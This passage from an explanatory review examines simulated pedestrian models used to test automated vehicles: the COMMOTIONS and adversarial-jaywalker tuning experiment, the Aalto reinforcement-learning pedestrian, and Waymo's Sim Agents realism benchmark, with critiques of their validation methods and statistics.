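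But the validation covered only who went first. The tuning experiment relies on post-encroachment time (PET), the time margin between the two road users, which a model can get wrong even when it predicts the order correctly. The pedestrians in the linked simulators were also all aged 19 to 34, and the researchers had asked them to imagine they were late for a meeting.

Markkula and colleagues also selected for parameter sets that avoided collisions in test encounters, and before comparing the model with real people they dropped those that left someone standing still indefinitely. The first choice makes sense for a model of normal behaviour, and the second removed what they regarded as a fault in the model, but the remaining simulated population includes few people who walk into cars or freeze.

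### Two cruder pedestrians

The first rival is the walker built into CARLA, the driving simulator the Leeds researchers used throughout. The walker's main controls, according to CARLA's code reference, are a destination, a top speed, and commands to start and stop. *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a fuller account of the experiment, describes how the walker behaves. The walker heads for its destination, stops if it detects a vehicle close by on its path, and sets off again when the path is clear. It never judges how fast a car is coming or whether there is time to cross.

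A developer who wants to use this walker in an open square has to label the surface as pavement, crossing or grass, the areas where walkers go by default, according to CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation*. In 2020, Jan, Kleen and Berns built their own simulated pedestrians for such places, with a "childlike" option that made some of them ignore vehicles (*Self-aware Pedestrians Modeling for Testing Autonomous Vehicles in Simulation*).

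The second rival model is an adversarial pedestrian, designed to create dangerous situations. Wang and colleagues mention one that other researchers trained to collide with the car, but for their own comparison they used a less extreme one, the adversarial jaywalker, which Muktadir (2024) describes in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*.

The jaywalker moves by social forces but switches between six states, including waiting, crossing and "frozen". In the frozen state it stops in the middle of the road, like someone who has panicked or dropped something. If a collision seems close, it can retreat the way it came. A formula from earlier research on gap acceptance determines when it starts to cross. Under this formula, a normal jaywalker would cross in front of a car 6.6 seconds away about half the time. A cautious one is a fifth less likely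 to cross than a normal one, a risky one is twice as likely, and an extreme one never waits.

Muktadir reports 30 trial runs against a simple simulated car. In some of them, the simulated jaywalker went back and forth so much that it walked up to 20 m to cover a 12 m crossing. Muktadir did not compare these paths with recorded ones. The Grenoble researchers did see people in Dalian hesitate and step back in front of cars, but nobody has established whether the simulated jaywalker combines these behaviours as real people do, or shows them about as often.

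### The first test: two pedestrians, two cars

Wang and colleagues first compared COMMOTIONS with CARLA's walker. The pedestrian stood 2 m back from the kerb and 4 m from the middle of the car's lane, and the car approached at 30 km/h. When the pedestrian appeared, the car's time to arrival (TTA) was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds, so it was between 50 and 150 m away.

Two programs drove the car. One was CARLA's Behavior Agent, a rule-based driver with cautious, normal and aggressive profiles. The other was Autoware, a complete open-source driving system that detects pedestrians with simulated sensors and plans around them. Each of the four combinations of pedestrian and car had 20 runs at each arrival time, for a total of 320 runs. For COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs covered five individuals, with four runs each.

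| | COMMOTIONS | CARLA's walker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None with either car | Several, mostly at 10 and 14 s |
| Crossed before the car | About 10% at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s | No clear trend |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s², CARLA's car | Under 20% at every arrival time | Over 80% at 6 s |

With Autoware, hard braking for COMMOTIONS pedestrians almost disappeared.

The middle row is the best evidence that COMMOTIONS is more realistic, because real people cross more often when they have more time. With CARLA's car, the built-in walker often went first even when the car was only six seconds away. But Wang and colleagues compared only the trend with earlier studies and did not check whether the percentages were right.

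The other two rows are weaker evidence of realism. A pedestrian model selected partly for avoiding collisions can be expected to have few of them. The two pedestrians also did not always start from the same place, because CARLA puts its walker at the nearest point on its own navigation map. At a given arrival time, a walker who starts further back reaches the road later, when the car is closer, so some collisions may be due to the walker's starting position rather than its decisions.

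Even so, a developer who tested the same car with each pedestrian would get very different impressions of it, because the car never hit one pedestrian and repeatedly hit the other.

### Looking for each person's worst moment

Wang and colleagues then looked for encounters that were risky but still plausible. They drew 100 individuals from COMMOTIONS and searched, for each one, for the arrival time between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the lowest PET. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a curve to the results so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty, and next tries the arrival time where a lower value seems most likely. The search ran for 60 rounds per individual, so it took at least 6,000 simulations. They used CARLA's driver because it can run large batches automatically.

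Eight of the 100 individuals produced a PET below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' limit for a safe encounter. Most of these narrow margins occurred when the car was 6 to 10 seconds away, and even then only in some runs. Some slow and cautious individuals had their narrowest margins when the car started more than 15 seconds away, because they set off late and took a long time to cross, but those margins were still around four seconds.

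The eight simulated pedestrians are useful for testing because small errors of judgement and unlucky timing were enough to make them risky, without their being suicidal. But they don't show that 8% of real pedestrians are risky. Markkula and colleagues found their parameter sets by searching through plausible values, without counting how common each kind of person is, and the Leeds search then looked for the worst moment for each one at the crossing. Wang says that the method does not approximate real crash rates, and that doing so would need data from crashes and near-crashes.

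### Tuning one braking distance

Wang and colleagues tuned the braking distance, which is how close a pedestrian must be before CARLA's driver makes an emergency stop. It could range from 4 to 25 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes steadily at 2.5 m/s², the researchers' limit for comfort. To stop within 4 m, it would have to brake at 8.7 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road.

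Tuning then meant solving this problem:

minimise the average time lost, subject to PET ≥ 1.5 s and braking ≤ 2.5 m/s² in every encounter

Time lost is how much longer the drive takes than it would without a pedestrian. The researchers did not try to maximise PET, because a very high PET may only mean that the car braked too early.

They solved the problem separately for three sets of eight encounters:

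- the eight risky COMMOTIONS individuals, each at their worst arrival time
- eight COMMOTIONS individuals at random arrival times
- eight jaywalkers at random arrival times

Afterwards they tested each tuned car, and the original one, on all 100 COMMOTIONS individuals at their worst arrival times.

| Car tuned against | Minimum PET | Mean PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
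| Nothing (original setting) | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky COMMOTIONS | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalkers | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning against random individuals gave the smoothest and quickest car, but that car still had encounters below the 1.5-second limit. Eight random encounters may not have included a difficult one. Tuning against the risky individuals eliminated those encounters with almost no loss of time. Tuning against jaywalkers also eliminated them, but the car braked hard more than twice as often and lost five times as much time.

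### Why jaywalkers made the car over-cautious

Every encounter in a set had to meet both limits, so the most difficult pedestrian largely determined the braking distance. If one jaywalker in eight freezes in the middle of the lane, the car has to start braking early enough for that one. Wang and colleagues say that this made the braking distance much larger.

CARLA's driver then applies the same braking distance to every pedestrian. Suppose an ordinary woman clears the lane when the car is still 12.5 m, or 1.5 seconds, from the crossing point. With a braking distance of 8 m, the car never brakes for her, but with 20 m it begins an emergency stop while she is still in the lane, almost a second before she would have cleared it. The longer distance is right for a person who is about to freeze but wrong for her, and the controller cannot distinguish the two.

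A more capable driving program could respond differently to different pedestrians. SUMMIT's planner, for example, estimates whether each person is attentive before deciding how to drive. Such a car might learn to deal with jaywalkers without braking early for everyone else, so some of the over-caution in the Leeds experiment comes from having only one number to adjust.

The added delay, a quarter of a second per encounter, would also hardly matter on a quiet street, although that average could hide a few long stops. The hard braking matters more to passengers and to anyone driving behind, but the jaywalker-tuned car braked hard less often than the original, which did so in 83% of runs.

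### How far the comparison can be trusted

The experiment shows that the pedestrian a car is tuned against can change the car. It is weaker evidence that tuning against risky human-like pedestrians gives the best car, because the final test favoured that approach.

The 100 test encounters included the eight that the researchers had used to tune the first car. These were the only ones in which the search had found a PET below 1.5 seconds, and the tuning procedure searched specifically for a setting that fixed them. The car tuned against jaywalkers had not encountered a COMMOTIONS pedestrian before the test. Nobody tested the COMMOTIONS-tuned car against jaywalkers, and it might have done badly.

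The risky and jaywalker sets also differed in timing, since the risky individuals appeared at their worst moments and the jaywalkers at random ones. Comparing jaywalkers with random COMMOTIONS individuals is fairer because both had random timing. In that comparison, the jaywalkers gave a larger minimum margin, 1.62 seconds against 1.23, but a worse ride.

The test also used the arrival times that were worst for the original car. A car that brakes at a different distance reaches the crossing at a different moment, so its own worst arrival times are probably different. The researchers did not repeat the search after tuning, so the figure of 1.80 seconds shows that the old arrival times are no longer dangerous, but others may be.

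Chance also affects the order of the results in the table, because each minimum PET is the lowest value among 100 encounters with random variation. Another round of runs could change the order. Wang and colleagues do not state whether the figures for the original car come from fresh runs or from the search. If they come from the search, each is the lowest of at least 60 attempts, and repeating the encounters with the original car would have made it look safer.

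They also do not report the three resulting braking distances, or whether any distance met both limits for all eight jaywalkers. If none did, every distance would have received the same kind of large penalty, leaving the procedure little basis for choosing among them.

Wang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that it covers one pedestrian, one vehicle and one parameter. They also tuned only CARLA's simple driver, although Autoware had braked more smoothly in the first test. A tuned braking distance is weak evidence about a system that already plans how to give way.

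The most serious limitation of the COMMOTIONS model for shared spaces is that its pedestrians can only speed up, slow down or stop along a fixed line, so they cannot step around a car. In the Sydney recordings, where a small electric car drove slowly through pedestrian areas, pedestrians most often reacted by changing path. The model also leaves out groups and eye contact, and its pedestrians predict the car's behaviour based on what would suit a human driver. Extending the model would be laborious because researchers have to write each mechanism by hand. This is one reason some researchers, including Wang, have turned to simulated pedestrians that learn how to cross.

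COMMOTIONS pedestrians react to the car during an encounter, but they don't change their habits after a hundred encounters with a car that always stops. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) proposes training the pedestrians and the car together, on the hypothesis that this makes encounters more realistic than training the car against fixed pedestrians does.

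### The case for extreme pedestrians

The jaywalker is still useful, because a model that reproduces normal behaviour will seldom produce the behaviour that precedes a serious accident. The COMMOTIONS population also contains few people who freeze, because of how its makers selected it.

Muktadir argues that automated vehicles have to cope with such people because human drivers already do. In one recording, a man on a four-lane road walks towards the lane of an approaching car, turns away as if he had changed his mind, and then suddenly crosses in front of it. In another, an adult pulls children across a road on a sledge and doesn't notice that they have fallen off in the first lane. A model that generates the most probable path will almost never produce either scene.

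Tuning a car for comfort and delay requires a simulated crowd in which difficult pedestrians are about as rare as they are on the street. Otherwise, accommodating them makes the car perform worse in every encounter. A robustness check looks for failures, so it can include extreme pedestrians more often than they occur in reality. A developer could therefore choose the braking distance using human-like pedestrians and then test the finished car against jaywalkers.

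That check needs a rule for which failures count. If a car takes half a second to react and can brake at 7 m/s², it needs about 9 m to stop from 30 km/h. It will hit a person who steps out 6 m ahead, whatever its settings, so the collision reveals no fault except perhaps that 30 km/h was too fast for the place. At 10 km/h, the limit in an Australian shared zone, the same car needs only about 2 m. Being ready for someone who freezes or turns back is therefore much easier in a slow shared space than at the Leeds crossing, although in a crowded square somebody may nearly always be within those 2 m.

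The developer can also vary how extreme the pedestrian is. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) does this for surrounding vehicles, using a single number to control how aggressively they confront the car under test. The jaywalker's four risk levels would allow something similar for pedestrians, but Wang and colleagues used only the default. Testing the car at all four would show whether it starts to fail with impatient pedestrians or only with those who never wait.

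## The Aalto model: a pedestrian that learns to cross under human limits

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, a paper led from Aalto University in Finland, describes a learning program that was given a pedestrian's goals and some human limits, then practised crossing simulated roads. The COMMOTIONS team, by contrast, wrote each mechanism by hand. The Aalto team checked the program for ten habits that researchers have observed in real pedestrians. They report that it had picked up all ten, but vehicles hit it in 7.5% of its attempts to cross.

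### Doing the best one can with poor eyesight

The approach rests on computational rationality, the theory that people do roughly as well as they can, given what they can see, how fast they can move and what they care about. If the theory is right, a modeller can specify these limits and goals and use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour.

Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, tested this idea on four patterns:

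- People accept a gap more often when the car's time to arrival (TTA) is longer.
- At the same TTA, they accept it more often if the car is faster, and therefore further away.
- They set off sooner in front of a car that is giving way if it approaches slowly.
- They also set off sooner if it stops further from them.

A simulated pedestrian with perfect eyesight crossed immediately whenever crossing was safe and showed none of these patterns. A version with noisy vision and a dislike of looming, the rapid growth in a car's apparent size as it comes close, showed all four. Versions with only one of these traits showed some of the patterns. The second pattern may be the best policy for someone with noisy vision, because their estimates of arrival time vary more for slow cars. Psychologists had treated it as an error of judgement.

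In a later experiment, people physically walked across a virtual road, and the researchers measured 19 effects on when and how fast they crossed. In *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) reproduced 13 of these effects with a simulated pedestrian that had both sensory limits and a realistic penalty for changing speed. With only the sensory limits it reproduced four, and with only the penalty it reproduced five. This supports including both, but each simulated person had been fitted to data from the same experiment, so the result is calibration rather than validation. The model also could not easily reproduce the differences between younger and older participants.

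### What the Aalto pedestrian can see and do

The Aalto pedestrian detects only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. It estimates a vehicle's distance from how far below the horizon the vehicle appears, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. If that is in radians, as in related Leeds work, the error is 5.7 degrees, which is larger than the angle being measured for a car 20 m away (4.6 degrees for someone with eyes 1.6 m above the ground). On that assumption, the formula that Wang and colleagues use gives a single glance a typical distance error of 11 m at 20 m, and 1.3 m at 5 m. A Kalman filter combines successive glances, as in COMMOTIONS.

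Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after a random delay that averages 0.35 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 m.

During training, she collects points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | +5 for the full width |
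| Being hit | −120 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle without a collision | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Walking or standing still | 0 |

The simulated pedestrian trained at marked crossings in one of CARLA's towns, among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The vehicles obeyed traffic lights, which the pedestrian could not see. The researchers stopped the vehicles from yielding to pedestrians, so that the model could not learn to rely on their yielding. Each attempt ended when the pedestrian got across, was hit or reached the 60-second limit.

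### When running beats waiting

Suppose the road is 7.2 m wide and a line of cars is approaching. The pedestrian can run across safely now, or wait for the cars to pass and then walk. Running takes 2.4 seconds, or eight decisions. If the 0.5-point penalty for running applies at every decision, she loses 4 points plus 0.48 for time. If she waits W seconds and then walks for six, she loses 0.2 × (W + 6) points. The two losses are equal when W is 16.4 seconds, so she should wait for a single car to pass but run ahead of a 20-second queue.

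The Aalto researchers don't specify how often the penalty for running is applied. If it is applied every tenth of a second, the pedestrian loses 12 points by running, which would be worthwhile only if she otherwise faced a wait of at least 56 seconds.

Discounting, which most reinforcement learning uses, matters even more. It reduces the value of a later reward by 1% for each step of delay. If a step is one decision, each 0.3 seconds of delay lowers the value of reaching the other side by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.06 from the time penalty. If the penalty for running also applies once per decision, she should run however short the wait. Her impatience may therefore come mainly from a technical setting that nobody chose to represent human impatience.

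The points also imply that the pedestrian should accept a strangely high risk of being hit. Standing at the kerb for the full minute loses her 12 points. Walking across at once earns her about 44 if she succeeds and loses her about 118 if a vehicle hits her halfway. If these were her only choices, she should walk whenever the chance of being hit was below 34%, or somewhere between 24% and 29% once later rewards count for less. Usually she can wait for a better gap, but in heavy traffic one may not come within the minute, and a real person would then find another place to cross.

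### Testing habits instead of paths

In the Grenoble tests, a low path error showed little about how people react to a car. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) found the same problem in three learned models of motorway driving. The models reproduced simple patterns, such as the car in front reaching a merging point first, but had trouble with subtler ones, such as changing lanes to let somebody in. Their root mean square error (RMSE) in position gave little indication of which human habits they had learned.

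The Aalto researchers therefore tested whether the simulated pedestrian's behaviour changed with the situation as real people's does. This suits vehicle testing, since a developer wants to know what happens when the car brakes earlier or approaches more slowly.

| Known regularity | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Longer TTA, more gaps accepted | Human data |
| Faster car at the same TTA, more gaps accepted | Human data |
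| Slower approach by a yielding car, earlier crossing | Human data |
| Car stops further away, earlier crossing | Human data |
| Longer wait, shorter gaps accepted | Direction only |
| Denser traffic, more hesitation | Direction only |
| Denser traffic, more abandoned crossings | Direction only |
| More danger, more running and stepping back | Direction only |
| Light traffic, crossing in one go | Direction only |
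| Dense traffic, crossing lane by lane | Direction only |

The last two are really one result, because the researchers counted every crossing as one kind or the other.

The human data for the first four came from the experiment that Wang and colleagues had used. In its 280 trials, twenty people in virtual reality headsets pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and the car never reacted to them. The effect of speed on whether people accepted a gap fell just short of statistical significance in these data, although other experiments have found such an effect. The Aalto pedestrian's curves had the same general shape as the human ones, but the times differed. The researchers attribute this partly to different starting positions and less steady vehicle speeds.

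For the other six, a match in direction is a weak test. A model would pass whether hesitation rose from 1% to 2% of crossings or from 10% to 90%, but a vehicle would have to handle very different behavior in the two cases.

Some of these tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers measured traffic density by counting the vehicles that passed near the crossing during each attempt, so longer attempts tend to count as denser traffic. With one vehicle every six seconds, someone who crosses within ten seconds meets one or two, which counts as light traffic, while someone who hesitates for 50 seconds meets eight, which counts as dense. The odds of hesitating rose nearly twelvefold with each step up in density, but some of that increase must come from this way of counting. The same problem affects abandoned and lane-by-lane crossings, which also take longer.

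To test for impatience, the researchers repeatedly offered the pedestrian the same gap and plotted the share of trials in which she had accepted it so far. That share can only rise, even if her patience doesn't change. If she accepted each gap with a fixed probability of 20%, she would have crossed in 20% of trials after one gap, 36% after two and 49% after three. A better test would measure whether she becomes more likely to accept the next gap in the trials where she is still waiting.

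The evidence that the pedestrian runs more in denser traffic is also weak, because the increase was slight and not significant at the 5% level. But the pedestrian did run and step back more often when a vehicle was less than five seconds away, a result that does not depend on how the researchers counted traffic.

The researchers say these behaviours emerged without anyone programming them separately. That is largely true, although they did provide a "step back" action and a penalty for near misses. Unlike the Leeds group, they did not remove the limits one at a time, so nobody knows which limits the behaviours depend on.

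### One collision in 13 attempts

The researchers then simulated 10,000 crossing attempts. The pedestrian reached the other side in 82.3%, was still on the near side or partway across when time ran out in 10.2%, and was hit in 7.5%. CARLA's built-in walker was hit in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts in the same traffic.

Fewer collisions make the Aalto pedestrian more realistic in this respect, but both figures are far from real life. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) counted 229 collisions with pedestrians over five years at 2,000 American crossings. None had a traffic signal or stop sign on the approaches, yet the average was one collision per crossing every 44 years. Even if only one person a day had used each crossing, vehicles would have hit about one pedestrian in 16,000. The simulated rate is one in 13,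 more than a thousand times as high, and unreported minor collisions are unlikely to account for such a difference.

Part of the reason is that real drivers often brake for someone in the road, while the simulated drivers were set not to yield. Real pedestrians, unlike the simulated ones, can also see the traffic lights. The rest may come from the simulated pedestrians' poor eyesight and from a scoring system that makes a considerable risk worth taking, but the published results do not separate these causes.

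A developer therefore cannot use this pedestrian to estimate how often a vehicle would hit people. If an AV hit the pedestrian in 2% of encounters, the cause could be a fault in the AV or the same misjudgements that lead to collisions with ordinary simulated traffic. Comparing two versions of the AV would be more informative, but the one with fewer collisions might only be better at coping with this pedestrian's particular mistakes.

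The Aalto pedestrian is more useful for finding failures. Unlike a COMMOTIONS pedestrian, it can stop between lanes, or start to cross, retreat and try again. If an AV braked for the pedestrian, saw it step back, and then set off just as it tried again, that would reveal a problem worth fixing. The researchers suggest this kind of use, but they have not yet tested an AV with the model. All the vehicles in their experiments were CARLA's background traffic.

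### A new map, and friendlier traffic

The researchers also moved the trained pedestrian model to a CARLA map it had not been trained on, with roughly similar traffic, and then trained it further there.

| | Original map | New map | New map after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Did not cross | 10.2% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Hit | 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

The simulated pedestrian crossed about as often on the new map, but collisions rose by about a quarter. Further training removed some of the extra collisions and made it more likely to finish crossing. These results show that it had not merely memorised the first town. But the same program controlled the traffic on both maps, so the change was much smaller than that between Hamburg and Dalian for the Clausthal simulator.

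In another test, the simulated pedestrian trained in lighter, slower traffic where vehicles gave way much more often. It hesitated less, ran and stepped back less often, and abandoned fewer crossings. The pedestrian was adapting to simulated drivers whose behaviour the researchers had chosen. They describe this as adapting to different traffic norms and cultural settings, but they did not compare it with people from any particular place. To represent a real city this way, a developer would need to know how drivers there behave and whether the points match how pedestrians there value time, effort and safety.

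### What a shared-space version would need

The Aalto pedestrian depends on road markings. It is always given its current lane, the distance to the next lane and the length of the crossing, and it can move only forwards or backwards along the crossing. None of that information exists in an unmarked square, where a pedestrian also has to be able to walk round a vehicle.

*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) adds some of what the Aalto model lacks. Its pedestrian chooses a direction and where to look, as well as a speed. She sees a vehicle less clearly when looking elsewhere, which matters in a square where one may come from behind. The driver also learns, so each adapts to the other. The simulated people differ in eyesight and in how much they mind changing speed, whereas the Aalto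 pedestrian has the same traits every time.

But the setting is still a zebra crossing. The pedestrian loses points for stepping onto the road outside it, and the driver loses 30 for failing to give way there. To model a shared space, the researchers would have to replace these penalties with something that represents courtesy, or the expectation that the other will give way. They would also need to decide whether drivers and pedestrians value it equally.

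They would also need more data. At the Leeds crossing, the researchers started with recordings of 311 pedestrians walking in one direction and 49,167 vehicles. After they excluded encounters that were too short or involved anyone else, 34 remained. A busy square would provide even fewer encounters between one pedestrian and one vehicle, because other people are nearly always present. Leaving those people out would make the model easier to fit but remove much of what makes a shared space difficult. A shared-space version would have to learn among groups, cyclists and other pedestrians, none of which either model includes.

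## The Waymo benchmark: scoring simulated road users learned from data

Johora and Müller had 104 recorded encounters from Hamburg to build and check the Clausthal simulator, and the Leeds researchers were left with 34 at their crossing. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more data. Its public motion dataset draws on 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours of traffic. In 2023 Waymo began inviting researchers to train simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians on this dataset, and it ranks the results by a realism score. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method.

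The score compares distributions of behaviour instead of single paths, which avoids many of the problems with average displacement error (ADE). But Waymo designed it for streets with road edges and traffic lights, and the simulated people never encounter a car that runs on unfamiliar software.

### One second of history, 32 futures

Simulated road users that replay recorded paths seem too aggressive, while cars that follow simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, are too accommodating. Montali and colleagues at Waymo wanted road users that fall between the two.

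Each test scene gives a model a map, the traffic signals and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. The model must generate the next eight seconds of movement for all road users in the scene, up to 128, including the AV that made the recording. It does this 32 times, because the same history can lead to different futures. The simulation runs as a closed loop, in steps of a tenth of a second.

The recording contains only one of these possible futures, and ADE would count the others as errors, as it did in the Grenoble tests. Waymo instead uses the 32 futures to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour was.

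To score speed, the program sorts one road user's simulated speeds, from all 32 futures and all time steps, into a histogram. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bins as 20. The program adds 0.1 to the count in each bin so that none has a probability of zero. It then looks up the probability of the real person's speed at each moment and takes the geometric mean of these probabilities.

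A smaller, invented example has four bins and ten futures of four steps each, which gives 40 simulated speeds. In the recording, a woman walks normally for two steps, slows for one and stands still for one.

| Walking speed | Recorded steps | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 m/s | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 m/s | 1 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 to 1.5 m/s | 2 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
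| Over 1.5 m/s | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | – | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Under model A, the four recorded speeds have probabilities of about 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(1/4), or 0.29. Model B's pedestrian never slows down, so the model scores close to 0. Model C has exactly the right proportions but scores only 0.35. For the same reason, real recordings submitted as simulations would not score 1.

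Montali and colleagues pooled the time steps so that a model would not have to reproduce each action at the exact moment it happened, but pooling discards the order of events. Model C gets the same score for speed whether its pedestrian stands still and then walks, or walks and then stands still. If a car is coming, the pedestrian may be letting it pass in the first case and crossing in front of it in the second. Other measures, such as the distance to the nearest road user, may distinguish the two cases, but the program pools that distance over time as well.

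### What counts towards the score

The current rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents* list ten measures. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) gives the weight of each measure and the results for the paper's own model, SMART-R1, which led the ranking when it was submitted.

| Measure | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.39 |
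| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Time to collision (vehicles only) | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Leaving the driveable area | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Running a red light (vehicles only) | 0.05 | 0.98 |

SMART-R1's realism score of 0.7858 is the sum of its results, each multiplied by its weight. The results for collisions and leaving the driveable area contribute 0.48 of that. The result for distance to the nearest road user, which comes closest to showing how near people let a car get, contributes only 0.04.

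None of the ten measures records who went first, which gap a pedestrian accepted or the post-encroachment time (PET). Time to collision, which sounds similar to PET, covers only vehicles. Montali and colleagues also defined it as the time until a road user hits the one it is following, so it leaves out a car heading for a pedestrian who is crossing its path.

The published results don't show how well the models simulate pedestrians and cyclists. Entrants must simulate both, but Montali et al. and the leading teams report a single score for all road users. A model could therefore rank highly mainly because it imitates cars well.

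According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the benchmark's score covers the AV and up to eight other road users whom the dataset marks for prediction. In a square with 60 people, it would leave out most of them. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the selection favours road users with long enough recorded futures, and adds collision and rule-violation rates for everyone who is moving.

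### Choosing the next half-second

Several of the leading models build on one called SMART, which generates movement much as a language model generates text. Its vocabulary consists of typical half-second movements, called motion tokens. For each road user, the model assigns every token a probability based on that road user's past movement, the nearby map and the other road users. The program then draws a token for each road user according to these probabilities and moves them all. It does this 16 times to simulate eight seconds.

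The program draws at random, so a pedestrian may wait in one future and cross in the next, though nobody wrote a rule for either. But Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that half-second pieces may make road users less responsive when a scene changes quickly. A car at 20 km/h covers 2.8 m in half a second.

The model in *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) instead first uses laser-scanner (lidar) data to forecast which parts of the scene will be occupied. It then gradually refines random noise into a set of paths for all road users, a process known as diffusion.

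### What closed-loop fine-tuning corrects

SMART first learns in an open loop, predicting each movement from the real movements before it. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own output. If a simulated cyclist drifts a few centimetres towards the kerb, the next prediction starts from a position no real cyclist was in, and the error can grow until the cyclist leaves the road.

Montali and colleagues tested a prediction model trained in an open loop. It scored 0.575 when it made a new prediction twice a second, but only 0.338 when it made ten a second, probably because it had more opportunities to build on its own mistakes.

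One remedy is to run the model on its own output during training. At each step, the training program takes the movements to which the model assigns the highest probabilities and picks the one that stays closest to the recorded path. The model then learns to recover from small errors.

Two groups, Pei and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues, add reinforcement learning. Their models generate complete futures, and training makes the choices that led to a higher realism score more likely. Pei and colleagues alternate this with further imitation to preserve what the model has learned about how real people move. Their procedure raised SMART's score from 0.7814 to 0.7858.

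Ahmadi and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the collision rate among scored road users from 5.67% to 4.53%. Before fine-tuning, a car entering a roundabout in one scene failed to yield to a pedestrian and hit them, and a cyclist in another scene rode off the road. Neither happened after fine-tuning. A collision rate of 4.53% in eight seconds is still far higher than on any real street.

Using the score as the reward also makes it a weaker check. The result is still validation in the sense that the test scenes are new to the model, but the model was trained to do well on these same ten measures. It could improve its score for spacing without getting any better at simulating whether a pedestrian waits.

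### Four models within a thousandth of a point

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list AutoWorld at 0.7865, a model called DecompGAIL at 0.7864, SMART-R1 at 0.7858 and RLFTSim at 0.7857. Ahmadi and colleagues report a higher figure for RLFTSim, 0.7867, but they assumed a perfect result for red lights to include older models in the comparison. That assumption adds about 0.001, more than the gap between first and fourth place. The standard error of such a score is about 0.0003, so the order of these four is weak evidence of which is the most realistic.

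Ahmadi and colleagues also scored the recorded paths and got about 0.829, so the leading models have little room to improve. They warn that scores may be levelling off because of flaws in the measure, not because the simulations are nearly perfect. Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, though researchers can still submit models for ranking.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean safer behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with simulated drivers that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored 0.755 and the best of these drivers scored 0.725, even though SMART collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys. A realistic simulated crowd can have some collisions, because real people also make mistakes, but those collisions would have to resemble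 real ones.

### What half a million scenes can teach

Waymo divides its recordings into overlapping scenes of about nine seconds, 486,995 of them for training. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) shows how much this quantity matters:

| Share of the training scenes | Realism score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6285 |
| 10% | 0.7028 |
| 20% | 0.7412 |
| 100% | 0.7594 |

The last fivefold increase added only 0.018, so the benefit is shrinking. But even 1% of the data is about 4,900 scenes, nearly 50 times the number of encounters from Hamburg. A model of this kind trained only on the existing shared-space recordings would probably do badly.

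Learned models can also learn behaviour that nobody programmed. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) notes that SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, confines pedestrians and cyclists to predefined pavements and crossings. Real people also walk through car parks, plazas and open spaces, and cyclists switch between road and pavement or ride against the traffic. Waymo's rules do not restrict where a simulated person can go, so a model can reproduce these movements if the recordings contain enough of them.

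### How much of it comes from places without markings?

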